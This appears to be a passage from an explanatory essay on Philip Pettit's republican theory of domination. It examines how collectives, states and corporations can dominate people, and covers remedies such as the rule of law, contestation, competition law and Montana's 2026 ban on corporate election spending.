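Kolodny objects that the people would not need to attack anyone themselves, because they could lift their check and let the state do it. Pettit replies that having a plan for checking the state does not give the people a plan for ceasing to check it. He finds the same mistake in Étienne de La Boétie, a sixteenth-century writer who argued that subjects keep a despot in power by obeying him and could bring him down by stopping. Pettit says the subjects have no plan for stopping together, even though they know how to obey together.

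The comparison with drivers is more convincing about mobs than about elections. If a majority votes for a party that has promised to strip a minority of its rights, the voters are following a ready plan, and each can expect many others to follow it too. The state would interfere with the minority, but at the voters' direction. To rule this out, Pettit must rely on constitutional limits to what a majority can demand, so his defence is only as strong as those limits. He also accepts that a people might use its democratic plans to change the constitution by means the constitution does not provide for, as Americans did in 1787. A people that did this might gain the power to persecute some of its members, but for Pettit that again means only that domination could arise.

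A check can also lapse without anyone planning it. If enough citizens separately lose interest in what happens to a minority, the state may be free to treat that minority as it likes. The state would then dominate the minority, though the people would not.

### Domination with nobody in charge

The café customers were at least ready to act together, but much of what limits people's lives involves no such readiness, and these critics want Pettit's account to cover it. Lovett and Pettit allow that a social structure can dominate people in a derived sense, by helping some agents to dominate others. Northerners who enforced the Fugitive Slave Act, which required the return of people who had escaped from slavery, helped to keep slavery going. Employers who would not hire women made wives more dependent on their husbands. But the slave-owners and the husbands were still the dominators in the basic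 sense.

Gädeke, who doubted that a mugger's brief power amounts to domination, thinks this leaves something out. On her structural account, domination consists in lasting social positions that give some people power and deprive others of it. It may be interpersonal, when a particular person holds power over another, or systemic, when norms and practices disempower someone whether or not any particular person does. Kolodny (2025), in *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, quotes her example of a woman who avoids depending on any particular man but still depends on the "impersonal, accumulated will" of everyone who keeps sexist norms alive in daily life. Gädeke does not count men as dominated, though they live under the same norms, because the norms give them power.

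Kolodny asks who the dominator is in such a case. Gädeke herself says that the people who keep the norms alive do not dominate the woman as such. The dominator can hardly be everyone who benefits, because some of them may have no power to affect her. Kolodny suggests we might call men a dominant group, but not a dominating one. He also imagines a society in which drivers often give lifts to white hitchhikers and never to Black ones. Refusing someone a lift does not seem to interfere with their choices, yet the pattern clearly leaves Black people worse off than white people. Kolodny thinks the complaint here is about social hierarchy, which he regards as the real wrong in any case.

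Jaarte, in *Capital Flight and Domination by Diffuse Collectives*, instead keeps people as the dominators but does not require them to be organised. In the paper's example, Alice and Andy own chemical plants on opposite banks of a river, upstream of Bart, a fisherman. The waste from one plant is harmless, but the waste from both would kill the fish. Without consulting each other, Alice and Andy each tell Bart that they will dump their waste unless he pays $1,000 a month for its disposal. Bart has no legal remedy, so he pays one of them. Neither could have forced him to pay on their own, because he could have paid the other, but between them they leave him no reasonable alternative to paying one of them.

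Jaarte calls Alice and Andy a diffuse collective. Such a collective dominates a person if and only if it meets three conditions. First, its members must share a behavioural propensity that constitutes uncontrolled interference with her basic liberties. They share a propensity when it would be rational for each of them, given their own aims and beliefs, to respond to some event in the same way. Second, the group must be identifiable under a description the public already recognises, such as "polluters". Third, its victims must lack the same kind of power over its members, because otherwise almost everyone in a complex economy would dominate almost everyone else.

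The river is not the best case for this theory. As long as Andy insists on being paid, Alice alone can decide whether Bart loses $1,000 a month, because Andy's waste is harmless without hers. If she knows this, she has a power over Bart that even Pettit could recognise. Jaarte's main example avoids this difficulty. A newly elected government promises to raise corporate taxes and strengthen trade unions, and hundreds of investors separately signal that they will move their money abroad. The government foresees a recession and gives up its programme. No single investor made the difference, and they had no common plan. Jaarte notes that capital flight played a large part in making François Mitterrand's French government retreat from the economic policies it had promised in 1981.

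Jaarte admits that a diffuse collective dominates only when it actually interferes, as the investors do by making it irrational for the government to carry out its policies. The investors are united as a group only by how they tend to behave. If the mere possibility of such behaviour were enough, Simpson's problem would return and possible collectives would dominate everyone. But requiring actual interference gives up what was distinctive about domination. A kindly master dominates his slave without interfering, whereas investors who were content to pay higher taxes would not dominate anyone, even if they could all leave tomorrow. Jaarte accepts this, and does not mind if sceptics prefer to speak of "quasi-domination".

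### Harm without a culprit

Pettit thinks that republicans can take such harms seriously without looking for a dominator behind each one. A complaint must be addressed to someone, but that can be a bystander who is able to put things right, even if someone else caused the harm. Often only the state is able to. When a new technology makes people's hard-earned skills redundant, for example, nobody may have interfered with them, but they can still complain to the state if it fails to provide for them. Pettit also warns against turning every complaint into an accusation, because politics then becomes a search for wrongdoers when it should be a way of improving institutions.

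This deals well with the river case. A law against dumping would protect Bart, whether or not we say that Alice and Andy dominated him. It helps less with capital flight, because the state itself has lost some of its freedom to act. A government that cannot raise taxes without causing a recession will struggle to pay for the protection Pettit wants from it. He could reply that the investors' power depends on laws about property and the movement of money, which states can change. But investors may respond to such changes by leaving too, and a state acting alone may not be able to afford that.

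## How can a state dominate its citizens, and what prevents it?

The state needs police, prisons, courts and taxes to protect people from one another, and these make it the strongest agent most people will ever face. Kolodny disagrees with Pettit about much else but shares his worry about this power. Pettit quotes Kolodny's remarks that "there are few limits on what the state can do to us" and that it is "all but impossible to escape the jurisdiction of some state".

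In *Antipower, Agency, and the Republican Case for Global Institutional Pluralism*, Macdonald traces state domination to citizens' two roles. They take part in the state when they vote, but they are also subject to it when it taxes or arrests them. If a body that people maintain for common purposes stops serving those purposes, the powers that made it useful become dangerous. Macdonald rejects the idea that people should avoid creating powerful bodies, because that would also mean losing their benefits.

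Pettit (2019), in *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, argues that a state can dominate its citizens even if none of its officials has unchecked power. A judge may be right that the law leaves her no choice about a sentence, since she could lose her post for refusing to impose it. She does not dominate the defendant, because she is not free to choose whether to interfere, but the state whose law she applies may. A state's laws can develop in a direction that none of its officials would have chosen, much as a company can reach a view that its directors reject.

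Pettit also considers handing the state over to a robot that has no will of its own and does whatever citizens might wish. He doubts that any robot could keep the law up to date as technology and people's sense of their own interests changed, but this prediction about technology may turn out to be wrong. His other objection would apply even to a perfect robot. Someone would have to decide to install it, and later generations would be subject to the will of the people who installed it unless they could decide whether to keep it.

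### Keeping people in

Pettit identifies three powers that would let a state dominate its citizens, which he calls corralling, discriminatory and discretionary power. Corralling power is the power to force people to live in the state's territory or to keep them there against their will. After East Germany built the Berlin Wall in 1961, it had this power even over citizens who did not want to leave.

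Everyone has to live under some state, but Pettit does not count this as corralling, because it is a result of history that no state brought about. The remedy for corralling is a right to leave, which the people uphold in their constitution or by firm custom. They may have voted for this right in a referendum, or they may leave it in place when they could remove it. Either way, a government cannot close the border just by passing a law.

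Pettit argues that the right to leave does not by itself prevent a state from dominating its citizens, because leaving is hard and permission to leave one country does not entitle anyone to enter another. Even if every border were open, every state might dominate its members, in which case people could choose only which state dominated them. Those who stay when they are free to go have perhaps consented to the state's rule, but consent does not rule out domination. In the ancient world, a foreigner who agreed to become a slave in order to live in Rome was still a slave.

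### Treating like cases differently

A state has discriminatory power when it can treat each person as it likes, without having to treat like cases alike. Suppose a ministry can renew or refuse shopkeepers' licences as it pleases. It renews nearly all of them, but last year it closed a shop whose owner had criticised the minister. The other shopkeepers have learned not to criticise the minister, even though they still have their licences.

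Pettit's remedy is the rule of law. He wants the constitution to require laws that apply to everyone in the same general terms, that people can understand and follow, that do not change too often, and that different agencies interpret in the same way. The ministry would then have to publish the conditions for a licence in advance, and a shopkeeper who met them could show that she was entitled to one. But this would do her little good if the ministry also decided whether it had followed the rules, so she needs a court that the minister cannot instruct or dismiss. Pettit therefore thinks that the rule of law may be effective only where the constitution divides power among bodies that check one another and makes at least the courts independent of the rest.

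Republicans used to call this arrangement a mixed constitution, and *Dispersing Power within the State* (Pettit 2024) traces it to Polybius, a Greek who came to Rome as a hostage in the second century BC. In the republic he described, only a magistrate could propose a law, but an assembly of citizens had to pass it. Two consuls shared the highest office. An ordinary citizen could appeal to one of ten tribunes against an official's action, or ask a court of fellow citizens to review a penalty a magistrate had proposed. Only fairly wealthy men could become magistrates, but they needed other people's votes to win office and to make laws.

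Jean Bodin, a French jurist who wrote soon after the St Bartholomew's Day massacre of Protestants in 1572, thought that a state could not work if it divided power in this way. He argued that laws are commands and so need a commander. Several commanders might contradict one another, and a single commander could not be bound by his own commands. Hobbes agreed, and compared a mixed constitution to a man with other men growing out of his sides. Pettit accepts that a state needs one final authority, but he says this can be the state as a whole. Oxford University is made up of its colleges working together under common rules, and is not an extra college alongside them. In Pettit's view, the legislature, the courts and the voters can form a single sovereign in the same way.

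This answers Bodin's claim that a divided state is impossible, but such a state may still work badly. As the case of the three directors showed, separate votes can easily produce contradictory judgments, so a state needs a way to reconcile what its courts, legislature and agencies decide. The more bodies that can block a decision, the less likely the state is to reach one. Pettit lists gridlock as a separate objection, and it should trouble republicans in particular, because a legislature that cannot pass an employment law leaves workers exposed to domination by their employers. Someone who worries mainly about private domination might reasonably accept a stronger central government to get such laws passed.

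### Choosing the law for everyone

A state could let anyone leave and treat all its citizens alike, and still impose a nationwide curfew that hardly anyone wanted. Pettit uses the term "discretionary power" for a state's ability to impose whatever uniform laws it likes, regardless of what its citizens think. The British Parliament claimed a similar power over the American colonists in the act that accompanied the repeal of the Stamp Act.

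Rousseau's remedy was for the citizens to make the laws themselves. He thought that if they were well informed and voted for the common good, the majority would express a general will that every citizen shared, and those who lost a vote would have been mistaken about what it was. Pettit sees no reason why the losers should accept this. They often have good grounds to suspect that the majority voted for its own interests, and a state that does whatever the majority commands can still dominate everyone else.

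He asks instead that citizens share equally in controlling the state. No citizen can set the state's terms alone, the way the woman set terms for the friend who held the key to her drinks cupboard, because the state has to deal with everyone else too. But all citizens can have ways to influence it, and can use them to hold it to considerations that matter to everyone.

Pettit imagines a country governed by a committee whose members argue for their proposals on grounds such as fairness, efficiency or privacy, and never merely because a proposal would benefit their own supporters. Citizens could hardly object to the committee's reasons. Pettit says the committee would still dominate them, because nothing forces it to keep reasoning this way.

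Elections supply some of that force. Pettit (2024), in *Democracy*, uses the term "selectional" for control over who holds office, which includes appointing judges, electoral commissioners and statisticians by open procedures. He thinks elections commit everyone to free speech and association, which citizens also need to challenge the government between elections, though he does not claim that elections find the best people. He would not elect judges or statisticians, because the need to win votes would give them a motive that could conflict with their work. Politicians who drew their own electoral districts would have a similar conflict of interest.

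Citizens also need to be able to contest what the government does once it is in office. An opponent of the curfew could ask a court whether it is constitutional, publish evidence that it does no good, or march against it. In Pettit's terms, she acts in the people's name as long as others accept her right to make the challenge, even if they support the curfew or expect her to lose. People who have no time for this can rely on campaigning organisations and inspectorates. Often nobody has to act, because a government that expects an outcry drops the plan. This control is easy to overlook because there is no court case or demonstration to count.

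### The prison and the tough-luck test

However well these checks work, they leave officials some choice, and Pettit needs a standard for how much is too much. His tough-luck test, which he added after *Republicanism*, draws on the different ways people react to accidents and hostile acts. A woman may be upset when a storm damages her roof, but she would resent a neighbour who did the same damage on purpose. If citizens control the state well enough, those who lose a decision have good reason to see their loss as bad luck, more like the storm damage than the neighbour's.

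Pettit's example is a decision to build a prison near a woman's home. Suppose the government compared six sites by criteria it had published beforehand, held a hearing at each, and chose the one near her because it was closest to the courts and the main road. She dislikes the result but has reason to think it would have been the same whoever lived there. Even if the minister is delighted because her district always votes against him, the decision passes the test as long as the system would have produced it without his hostility. It fails if he added a criterion at the last moment to spare a district that supports him.

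One such failure does not make the whole state illegitimate. Pettit allows for isolated breaches, ideally ones that people can correct, for example by asking a court to overturn the minister's decision. The woman does not have to be content with a decision that passes the test, and she can go on campaigning against the prison. A decision can pass even if she is wrongly convinced that the minister chose the site out of spite, because the test is whether she has good reason to think so.

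She may find this hard to judge, since nobody can know what the decision would have been without the minister's hostility. A series of decisions gives better evidence. If the last prison, the incinerator and the motorway all went to the same district, its residents have reason to doubt that they were just unlucky, even if each choice followed from a neutral rule such as buying the cheapest land. Pettit counts indifference as well as hostility, so he can treat this pattern as a failure, but officials who followed a published rule will deny that they were indifferent.

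Pettit's test is not enough on its own. A lottery to decide who is enslaved would involve no hostility towards the people picked, and they could put their fate down to bad luck. Pettit can rule this out because he separately requires the state to establish basic liberties for everyone and to protect them against its own interference.

### Who benefits from the checks?

Judges and central bankers do not usually stand for election, so the checks they operate can look like rule by an elite. In *Legitimacy, not Justice*, Hickey quotes the legal philosopher John Finnis, who complained of a "drift everywhere towards the subjection of legislative to judicial power". Finnis was speaking at the launch of the Judicial Power Project, whose supporters think judges have taken over decisions that belong to legislatures.

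Pettit acknowledges that measures to restrain majorities can seem to sideline the people. He replies that the people indirectly control the bodies involved, because they can amend the constitution that sets up those bodies, and because open procedures govern who is appointed and what their tasks are. In *Depoliticizing Democracy* (2004), he had already argued that taking some decisions away from elected politicians is consistent with democracy, as long as democracy consists of more than elections.

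Pettit weakens this reply by also wanting the constitution to be hard to amend, so that a temporary majority cannot remove its protections. The harder it is to amend, the less control the people have over a court that interprets it in a way most of them reject.

In *Guarding Against Imperium*, Dzoba argues that Pettit's design leaves citizens too weak even against the politicians they elect. By Pettit's own definition, citizens control the state only if they influence lawmaking and can use that influence to push the laws in a direction they want. Dzoba argues that legislators have much more influence than ordinary citizens, and that Pettit's design doesn't guarantee that citizens' influence will change what the legislature does. Dzoba would make it easier for people without money to stand for office, and would give ordinary citizens direct means of checking legislators.

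The Roman tribunes are a precedent, and inspired the political theorist John McCormick's "Machiavellian democracy". White (2014) discusses McCormick's account in a survey that also looks for ways to counter oligarchy, which he considers a constant risk in capitalist societies. Pettit can accept such proposals without giving up his theory. Dzoba quotes him as saying that there may be a better design than his own, perhaps a radically different one.

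Contestation also favours people who are already organised. A residents' association with a retired barrister on its committee may keep the prison out of its street, while tenants across town, who have never met, learn that it will be built near them only when construction begins. The tenants can hardly put that down to bad luck. Pettit wants safeguards against the influence of wealthy and cultural elites, and he expects inspectorates and citizens' assemblies to speak for people who cannot easily speak for themselves. Kolodny thinks fully equal informal influence may be unattainable, since it would require a culture and an economy that strengthened the weak against the strong, and perhaps limits on free expression. If he is right, contestation will always favour some people, and public advocates can only reduce the inequality.

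Equal votes do not prevent domination. On Kolodny's account, two people have equal influence through voting if their votes are equally likely to decide the outcome, assuming that every pattern of other votes is equally likely. When five people decide by majority, one person's vote is decisive if the other four split two against two. This happens in 6 of the 16 possible patterns, so each voter has a 3/8 chance of being decisive. Now suppose that three of the five belong to one religious community and always vote together against the other two. The other two can never decide the outcome, because the three already form a majority, but by Kolodny's measure each of the two still has a 3/8 chance. Kolodny admits that assuming equally likely patterns is "utterly artificial and unrealistic", and that his standard allows permanent minorities and gerrymandering, the drawing of electoral districts to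 favour one side.

Pettit asks for more than this. A minority that loses every vote to the same majority has good reason to suspect a hostile will, so the system fails the tough-luck test even though everyone's vote counts the same. The minority needs rights that the majority cannot vote away, and courts that will enforce them. Republicans who want to protect minorities therefore cannot do much to satisfy people who object to unelected judges, because taking power from the courts would give more of it to that same majority.

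### Four questions to ask of a check

Neither Pettit nor his critics offer a short test for whether a particular check will work, so the four questions below are an inference from their arguments.

1. *Can the power-holder lift it?* If a government can suspend the right to leave by decree, the right is only self-restraint. The same is true of a court if the minister can dismiss its judges when they rule against him.
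2. *Can those affected set it in motion?* A Roman citizen could go to a tribune himself. An inspector who investigates only at the minister's request is little use to a shopkeeper who has lost her licence.
3. *Can the checker see and act in time?* A court cannot stop a plan that the government has kept secret, and a ruling that comes after the prison has opened will probably not move it.
4. *Does the checker gain unchecked power of its own?* An electoral commission has one narrow task, which limits the harm it can do. A court that can strike down any law has a much wider power, and other bodies need some say over who sits on it and how long they serve. But the more say they have, the easier it becomes for a government to fill the court with its friends.

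## How can a firm dominate people, and what prevents it?

A firm has no police or prisons, and people can often refuse to deal with it. Its power over them depends on how much they would lose by refusing.

Every firm affects other people's lives when it decides what to make, whom to hire and what to charge, but it may have little choice in these decisions, as Bennett and Claassen (2022) point out in *The Corporate Power Trilemma*. In economists' model of perfect competition, a bakery loses all its customers if it charges slightly more than its rivals, and all its bakers if it pays slightly less. A firm has market power to the extent that it can change its prices, wages or working conditions and still stay in business. This is close to what Pettit means by being able to interfere at will, though a bakery that can only raise the price of its cakes poses little threat to anyone's basic liberties.

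### Workers, customers, opponents and governments

An employer who can dismiss people at will can penalize them for almost anything they do, including what they say about politics outside work. The size of the penalty depends on what other jobs they could get. A worker who could start an equally good job next week would lose a week's pay, but if finding one would take her six months, her employer can in effect fine her half a year's pay for contradicting a manager.

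Customers are in a similar position when they have no real alternative. A village may have only one electricity supplier, and a social network may be hard to leave because everyone else uses it. If the company can cut off a customer for complaining, she has reason to keep quiet even if it has never cut anyone off.

A firm can also wear down its opponents in court. Suppose a tenant sues a large property company over repairs. The company has staff lawyers and can keep appealing until she runs out of money. Smith (2018), in *The Curious Case of Ronald McDonald's Claim to Rights*, quotes List and Pettit's observation that group agents have a "mortality-free time-horizon" and feel no anxiety, so a long case is much harder on the tenant. This weakens her other protections, because a legal right against her landlord or her employer protects her little if she cannot afford to enforce it.

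Firms gain power over governments by lobbying, paying for election campaigns and funding think tanks. In weak states, some also provide their employees with health care and schools in the government's place, so a worker who loses her job may also lose her child's school place. A large firm can also threaten to move abroad. Because it is a single agent, it can tell a minister what it will do if a bill passes, whereas investors can defeat a government's programme only through their separate decisions. If the minister drops the bill because of the threat, the firm has helped to choose the law for everyone.

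In *Wealth and Power*, Bennett, Brouwer and Claassen use Walmart to illustrate how wealth can turn into political influence. Walmart has spent between $6 million and $8 million a year on lobbying in the United States. It has opposed a higher federal minimum wage and supported food stamps, which bring it about $13 billion in revenue, partly from its own employees. Its lobbying costs less than a thousandth of that revenue. Such returns give a firm a reason to lobby, but they are not evidence that Walmart changed any law or has power over politics.

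### A fully corporate world

In 2015 Pettit sketched a fully corporate world, in which people would face powerful firms wherever they turned. He argues that a firm with unchecked power over people's basic liberties dominates them, however considerate its managers are. This follows from the definition of domination once we accept that firms are agents, and it applies even to a single company in a single town. He also warns that such power could spread until nobody can get away from it. This claim about where economies are heading could be false even if he is right about what domination is.

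The warning has some basis, because a firm's powers can reinforce one another. Bennett and Claassen explain that a firm with few competitors has more money to spend on lobbying and more to gain from it, since rivals will not compete the benefits away. If it persuades the legislature to weaken employment law, it gains more power over its workers too. But firms go bankrupt, lose customers to newcomers and oppose one another's lobbying, so the process need not end in Pettit's corporate world.

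### Whose rights are a company's rights?

Companies have also tried to use constitutional rights against laws that restrain them. In 2014 Seattle decided to raise its minimum wage to $15 an hour in stages, and gave firms with fewer than 500 staff longer to comply. McDonald's and other franchise businesses sued, claiming that a large corporate person was entitled to the same treatment as a small one. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case. In 2014, however, it had allowed Hobby Lobby, a company with about 21,000 staff, to exclude certain contraceptives from its employees' health insurance on religious grounds.

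Pettit seems to invite such claims, because he thinks firms are agents and even persons, in the limited sense that they can make commitments and answer for them. But he denies that they have any rights of their own. His argument runs as follows:

1. A company's rights are really its members' rights of association, which they exercise through the company.
2. Rights of association should answer equally to the interests of everyone, including people outside the association.
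3. So a company's rights should answer equally to everyone's interests too.

On this view, companies should be able to own property, sign contracts and go to court to the extent that these powers benefit people in general. But a company cannot object that a law wrongs the company itself, rather than its workers, owners or customers.

Pettit's example of a right that fails this test is a company's right to spend money on politics. Suppose a chief executive spends $5 million of her company's money on an election. The company's shareholders and employees could already vote, campaign and donate as individuals. The company's right to spend mostly gives her much more influence, at other people's expense. Pettit describes such an executive as "super-empowered". If everyone has an equal interest in influencing the government, it is hard to see how this right could serve everyone's interests equally.

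The US Supreme Court reached the opposite conclusion in *Citizens United* (2010), which allowed companies to spend unlimited amounts on political advertising that they do not coordinate with a candidate. *Corporate Person-hood and Constitutional Rights for Corporations* points out that the majority opinion relies on the idea that corporations are "associations of citizens" and never calls them people, though critics often accuse the court of treating them as people. Blair and Pollman (2015), in *The Derivative Nature of Corporate Constitutional Rights*, find that the court has long used this idea to justify corporate rights.

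Pettit and the court therefore have much the same starting point but disagree about equality. Constance Van Kley, a law professor at the University of Montana, explains in MTPR's *'Montana Plan' ballot initiative aims to end dark money spending in Montana* (2026) that *Citizens United* stopped governments from restricting political speech just to level the playing field. Pettit's second premise requires something close to that levelling. Someone who thinks the state should never limit one person's speech to strengthen another's will reject that premise, whatever they think companies are.

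Other critics reject the first premise. Macey and Strine (2019), in *Citizens United as Bad Corporate Law*, argue that a corporation is not an association of citizens. *Neither Persons nor Associations* (2022) describes it as a separate legal entity that owns property and owes its existence to privileges granted by government, so its members' rights do not pass to it. This describes many large companies well. A nurse whose pension fund holds shares in 2,000 firms probably can't name most of them, and she hasn't joined with the other shareholders to express an opinion. But the paper also concludes that corporations cannot properly assert constitutional rights against the government that created them. Accepting this would make it easier to restrain Walmart, but it would also take rights away from an incorporated newspaper that criticises the government.

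### Could a firm have rights of its own?

Smith thinks that List and Pettit have not justified holding groups responsible as persons while denying them the rights of persons. List and Pettit argue that things can go well or badly only for individuals, or at least only for sentient beings. Smith replies that *The Economist* has goals, such as ending capital punishment, and that we can tell whether it is achieving them. They also argue that individuals create groups for their own benefit and may therefore decide what rights to give them. Smith compares this to an episode of *Black Mirror* in which a woman has a digital copy of herself made to run her household. The copy thinks and panics as she would, and it seems barbaric to say that its rights depend on what its creator wanted it for.

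List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, gives a better answer by distinguishing rights that an agent has because it matters in itself from rights that we give it because doing so is useful. A doctor's professional powers are of the second kind, and List thinks all of a company's rights are too, because a company has no conscious experience. He adds that companies could have free-speech rights only if this served the interests of human society, and he considers it "at least contentious" that it did in *Citizens United*.

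Smith asks why feeling should matter for rights such as property and free speech if it does not matter for responsibility. The philosopher Martin Kusch had similarly asked why these differences don't show that groups are not persons at all. But Smith's own example seems to support List. The treatment of the digital copy is disturbing because the copy appears to suffer. If *The Economist* fails to end capital punishment, the people who suffer are prisoners and perhaps its disappointed staff.

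Smith instead bases rights on who can dominate whom. On her account, a person, human or corporate, has whatever rights it needs to make commitments without being subject to someone else's arbitrary power. A large employer usually has fewer rights against its workers than they have against it, because the workers are the ones at risk of domination. A newspaper has a right against the state to publish, and Smith thinks this right counts whether or not it benefits any individual.

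In practice, Pettit can also protect the newspaper, since readers and journalists need a free press. The two views differ here only if a company is at another agent's mercy and no human being is worse off for it, and it is hard to think of such a case in which the company deserves much sympathy. A more practical difference is that Smith denies that members' rights simply transfer to their group. Even if each of Hobby Lobby's owners has a right of conscience, it does not follow that the company has one. Pettit starts by tracing a company's rights to its members, but he could also object to the Hobby Lobby decision, because the interests of the 21,000 employees count as much as those of the owners.

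Defenders of corporate rights can also accept Pettit's standard and argue that companies meet it. Holloway (2015) argues in *Are Corporations People?* that respect for corporate rights has been essential to America's development as a free and prosperous society. Because this claim is about what benefits people, each right has to be assessed separately. The case for a right to sign contracts is much stronger than the case for a right to pay for election advertising. One can therefore oppose corporate political spending without wanting to abolish corporate personhood, a proposal that Gindis and Singer consider misguided in *The Corporate Baby in the Bathwater*.

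### Taking companies out of elections

Two American states have recently tried to keep companies' money out of politics. In November 2026, about 65% of Montana's voters approved Initiative 194, according to the early count in Thomas (2026), *Montana Passes Trio of Ballot Issues*. The initiative bars "artificial persons" from giving anything of value to candidates, parties or ballot campaigns. Montana had banned corporate election spending in 1912, after years of domination by mine owners known as the Copper Kings. The Supreme Court struck down that law in 2012 because it conflicted with *Citizens United*.

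The new measure uses a different legal theory. KTVQ's *Montana passes I-194 to limit corporate spending on elections* explains that it redefines the powers Montana grants to corporations so that they no longer include spending on elections, rather than limiting how much a corporation may spend. Hawaii adopted a similar law in May 2026. Bradley Smith, a former chairman of the Federal Election Commission, objects in UA.News' *Montana voters vote on limiting corporate political spending* that a state cannot escape the constitution by calling a right a power. Opponents have challenged both laws in federal court. They filed the suit against Montana's less than 48 hours after the vote, according to Between The Lines' *Montana Voters Back Bold New Challenge to Supreme Court's 'Citizens United'*.

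Even if the laws survive, they will solve only part of Pettit's problem. They stop executives from using shareholders' money to increase their own political influence, but a rich enough founder can use personal wealth instead. UA.News' *Montana approves limits on corporate election spending* notes that under Montana's law, Elon Musk can still spend his own money on elections, although his companies Tesla and SpaceX cannot spend theirs. Brendan Glavin of OpenSecrets, which tracks political spending, told MTPR that people who want to spend on elections will find a way.

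The ban also covers trade unions and nonprofit organisations. Some of these groups hide the names of wealthy donors, which is one reason for the law, but others let people of modest means pool their money. Applying the ban to the second kind could weaken some of the people Pettit wants to protect.

Hawaii's law also risks replacing domination by firms with domination by the state. Holtzman Vogel's *Hawaii Governor Signs First-of-Its-Kind Legislation to Circumvent Citizens United* quotes the law's declaration that a corporation's existence is "not a right but a conditional grant of legal status", which the state may withdraw completely at any time. If a government could withdraw that status from any organisation it chose, every incorporated union, charity and newspaper would depend on its good will. To prevent this, the law would have to apply to all organisations on the same terms, and independent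 courts would have to enforce it.

### Accept them, break them up or make them accountable?

Keeping firms out of elections would not stop them from dismissing workers or overcharging customers. Bennett and Claassen compare three broad strategies for dealing with corporate power, and argue that each gives up something valuable:

| Strategy | What it achieves | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Accept powerful firms | Economies of scale and low agency costs | Balance of power |
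| Make firms compete, if necessary by breaking them up | Balance of power and low agency costs | Economies of scale |
| Make firms accountable to the people they affect | Balance of power and economies of scale | Low agency costs |

Power is balanced when a firm's owners have no more power over other people than those people have over them. Economies of scale are the savings from producing in large quantities. Agency costs are the losses that arise when some people act on behalf of others, such as the time spent supervising managers and settling disagreements about what they should do. Under the trilemma, a society can fully achieve any two of balanced power, economies of scale and low agency costs, but not all three. It can also compromise and have some of each.

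Bennett and Claassen use the example of an electricity monopoly to show that breaking up a firm can raise prices. Suppose the monopoly has one large power plant, produces a unit of electricity for 10 cents and sells it for 15. If four smaller companies can each produce a unit for 12 cents, competition may bring the price down to about 12. But if a unit costs the smaller companies 17 cents to produce, customers will pay more than the monopoly charged, even though no company is now exploiting them.

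Accountability avoids this loss because the firm can stay large. At its purest, it gives everyone the firm affects representatives on the board, though most proposals concentrate on workers. Bennett and Claassen rely on the legal scholar Henry Hansmann, who argued that agency costs rise as the people in charge become more diverse in what they want. Investors mostly want profits, but skilled and unskilled workers may want different things, and regular customers may want something else. A board that represents them all will take longer to agree and find it harder to supervise managers. It is also more likely to face the discursive dilemma, since majority votes are most reliably consistent when members' opinions line up. Hansmann's theory would explain why investors own most firms, and why the exceptions, such as dairies owned by farmers, tend to have owners who want the same thing. Some economists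 dispute his account.

Accepting powerful firms avoids both costs but leaves people exposed to their power. The best case for it is that the alternatives might leave everyone poorer, including the workers and customers they are meant to help. Someone who cares only about total welfare could accept that exposure if the savings were large enough, but someone who also cares about equality would need larger savings, because the gains from market power go mainly to shareholders, who tend to be richer.

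Republicans can accept some powerful firms, provided the firms cannot threaten people's basic liberties. Bennett and Claassen suggest instead that for republicans any imbalance of power may count as domination, and that no cost saving makes it harmless. But Pettit's eyeball test requires only enough protection that people have no good reason for fear or deference. A large supermarket may have more power over its customers than they have over it without giving any of them reason to fear it or defer to it.

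The trade-off is also sharper in some industries than in others. Staying small costs window-cleaning firms little but semiconductor makers a lot. Opening a protected market to foreign competitors can reduce a firm's power without making it smaller. New technology can also help small producers, but it may just move the power elsewhere. Uber and Airbnb have made it easier for individuals to sell rides and rooms, but the platforms themselves have become highly concentrated.

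### Law, unions and votes at work

Bennett and Claassen leave ordinary regulation, such as safety and environmental law, out of their trilemma. They ask what to do about the power firms still have after regulation has reduced it as far as possible. This matters for Pettit, who relies mainly on law to prevent private domination. A law against dismissal without good cause, for example, reduces an employer's power without making the firm smaller or putting workers on its board.

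Such a law still needs enforcement. An employer can claim that it fired a critic for poor work, and she may have to prove otherwise against a company with better lawyers. A union can pay for her case, or call a strike if the company ignores the rules. Because its members fund and run it, it can act without waiting for an inspector. A union can also become powerful, so its members need ways to control its leaders.

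Seats on the board give workers a say before decisions are made, which a court case rarely does. But if workers have only a third of the votes, the shareholders' representatives can outvote them every time, leaving them like a permanent minority in a democracy. Firms can also avoid sharing power by changing who counts as a worker. The British retailer John Lewis is owned by its workforce, who get benefits such as discounted gyms and holiday homes, but its cleaners get none of this because contractors employ them. Bennett and Claassen point out that John Lewis chose its egalitarian principles voluntarily, and they expect firms to resist even harder when the law imposes such principles.

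Public ownership makes a firm answerable to voters through the state. That may suit a water company with no possible competitors. But it adds to the state's power, and a customer with a complaint depends on ministers and officials with many other duties.

Company law and competition law constrain the firm itself. Company law could require shareholders to approve any political spending, which would at least stop executives from deciding alone how to use shareholders' money. Competition law can block mergers, ban price-fixing, stop dominant firms from abusing their position and, in rare cases, split them up. The authorities usually judge these matters by the effect on consumers, which leaves plenty of room for disagreement. In the 2000s, for example, European authorities were stricter with Microsoft than American ones, although both used this standard. Harm to workers can also go uncounted.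 If the only two hospitals in a town merge and their charges stay the same, patients may notice no difference, but a nurse who falls out with her manager now has no other hospital in town to work for.

### When leaving is enough

Defenders of markets can reply that competition prevents most of this domination more easily. Bennett and Claassen note that political theorists rarely take this option seriously, and name Robert Taylor as an exception. The reply is strong on republican grounds. If a worker can leave today and start an equally good job tomorrow, her employer has almost nothing to threaten her with. She doesn't need a court, inspector or committee to protect her, and she doesn't have to persuade anyone that she has a good reason to leave. Her employer can't take this protection away unless it can buy up its rivals or make a deal with them. Competition also doesn't give anyone new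 power over her, whereas relying on the state might give an official such power.

But this holds only under demanding conditions. Other employers must be hiring on similar terms, and they must not collude to keep wages down or to refuse people whom one of them has dismissed. The worker must be able to find out about other jobs and support herself until she gets one. She must be able to move without losing her home, her health insurance or her right to stay in the country. New firms must be able to enter the market and hire away workers whom existing firms mistreat.

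Most of these conditions depend on law. Competition authorities have to stop employers from colluding, and the state may have to provide income and medical care between jobs. A defender of markets who accepts this is closer to Pettit than the contrast between markets and regulation suggests, though they will still disagree about what to do once the conditions are in place. Pettit's opponents can argue that dismissal rules and board seats for workers would then add costs but little protection, and they may be right about workers who can easily change jobs.

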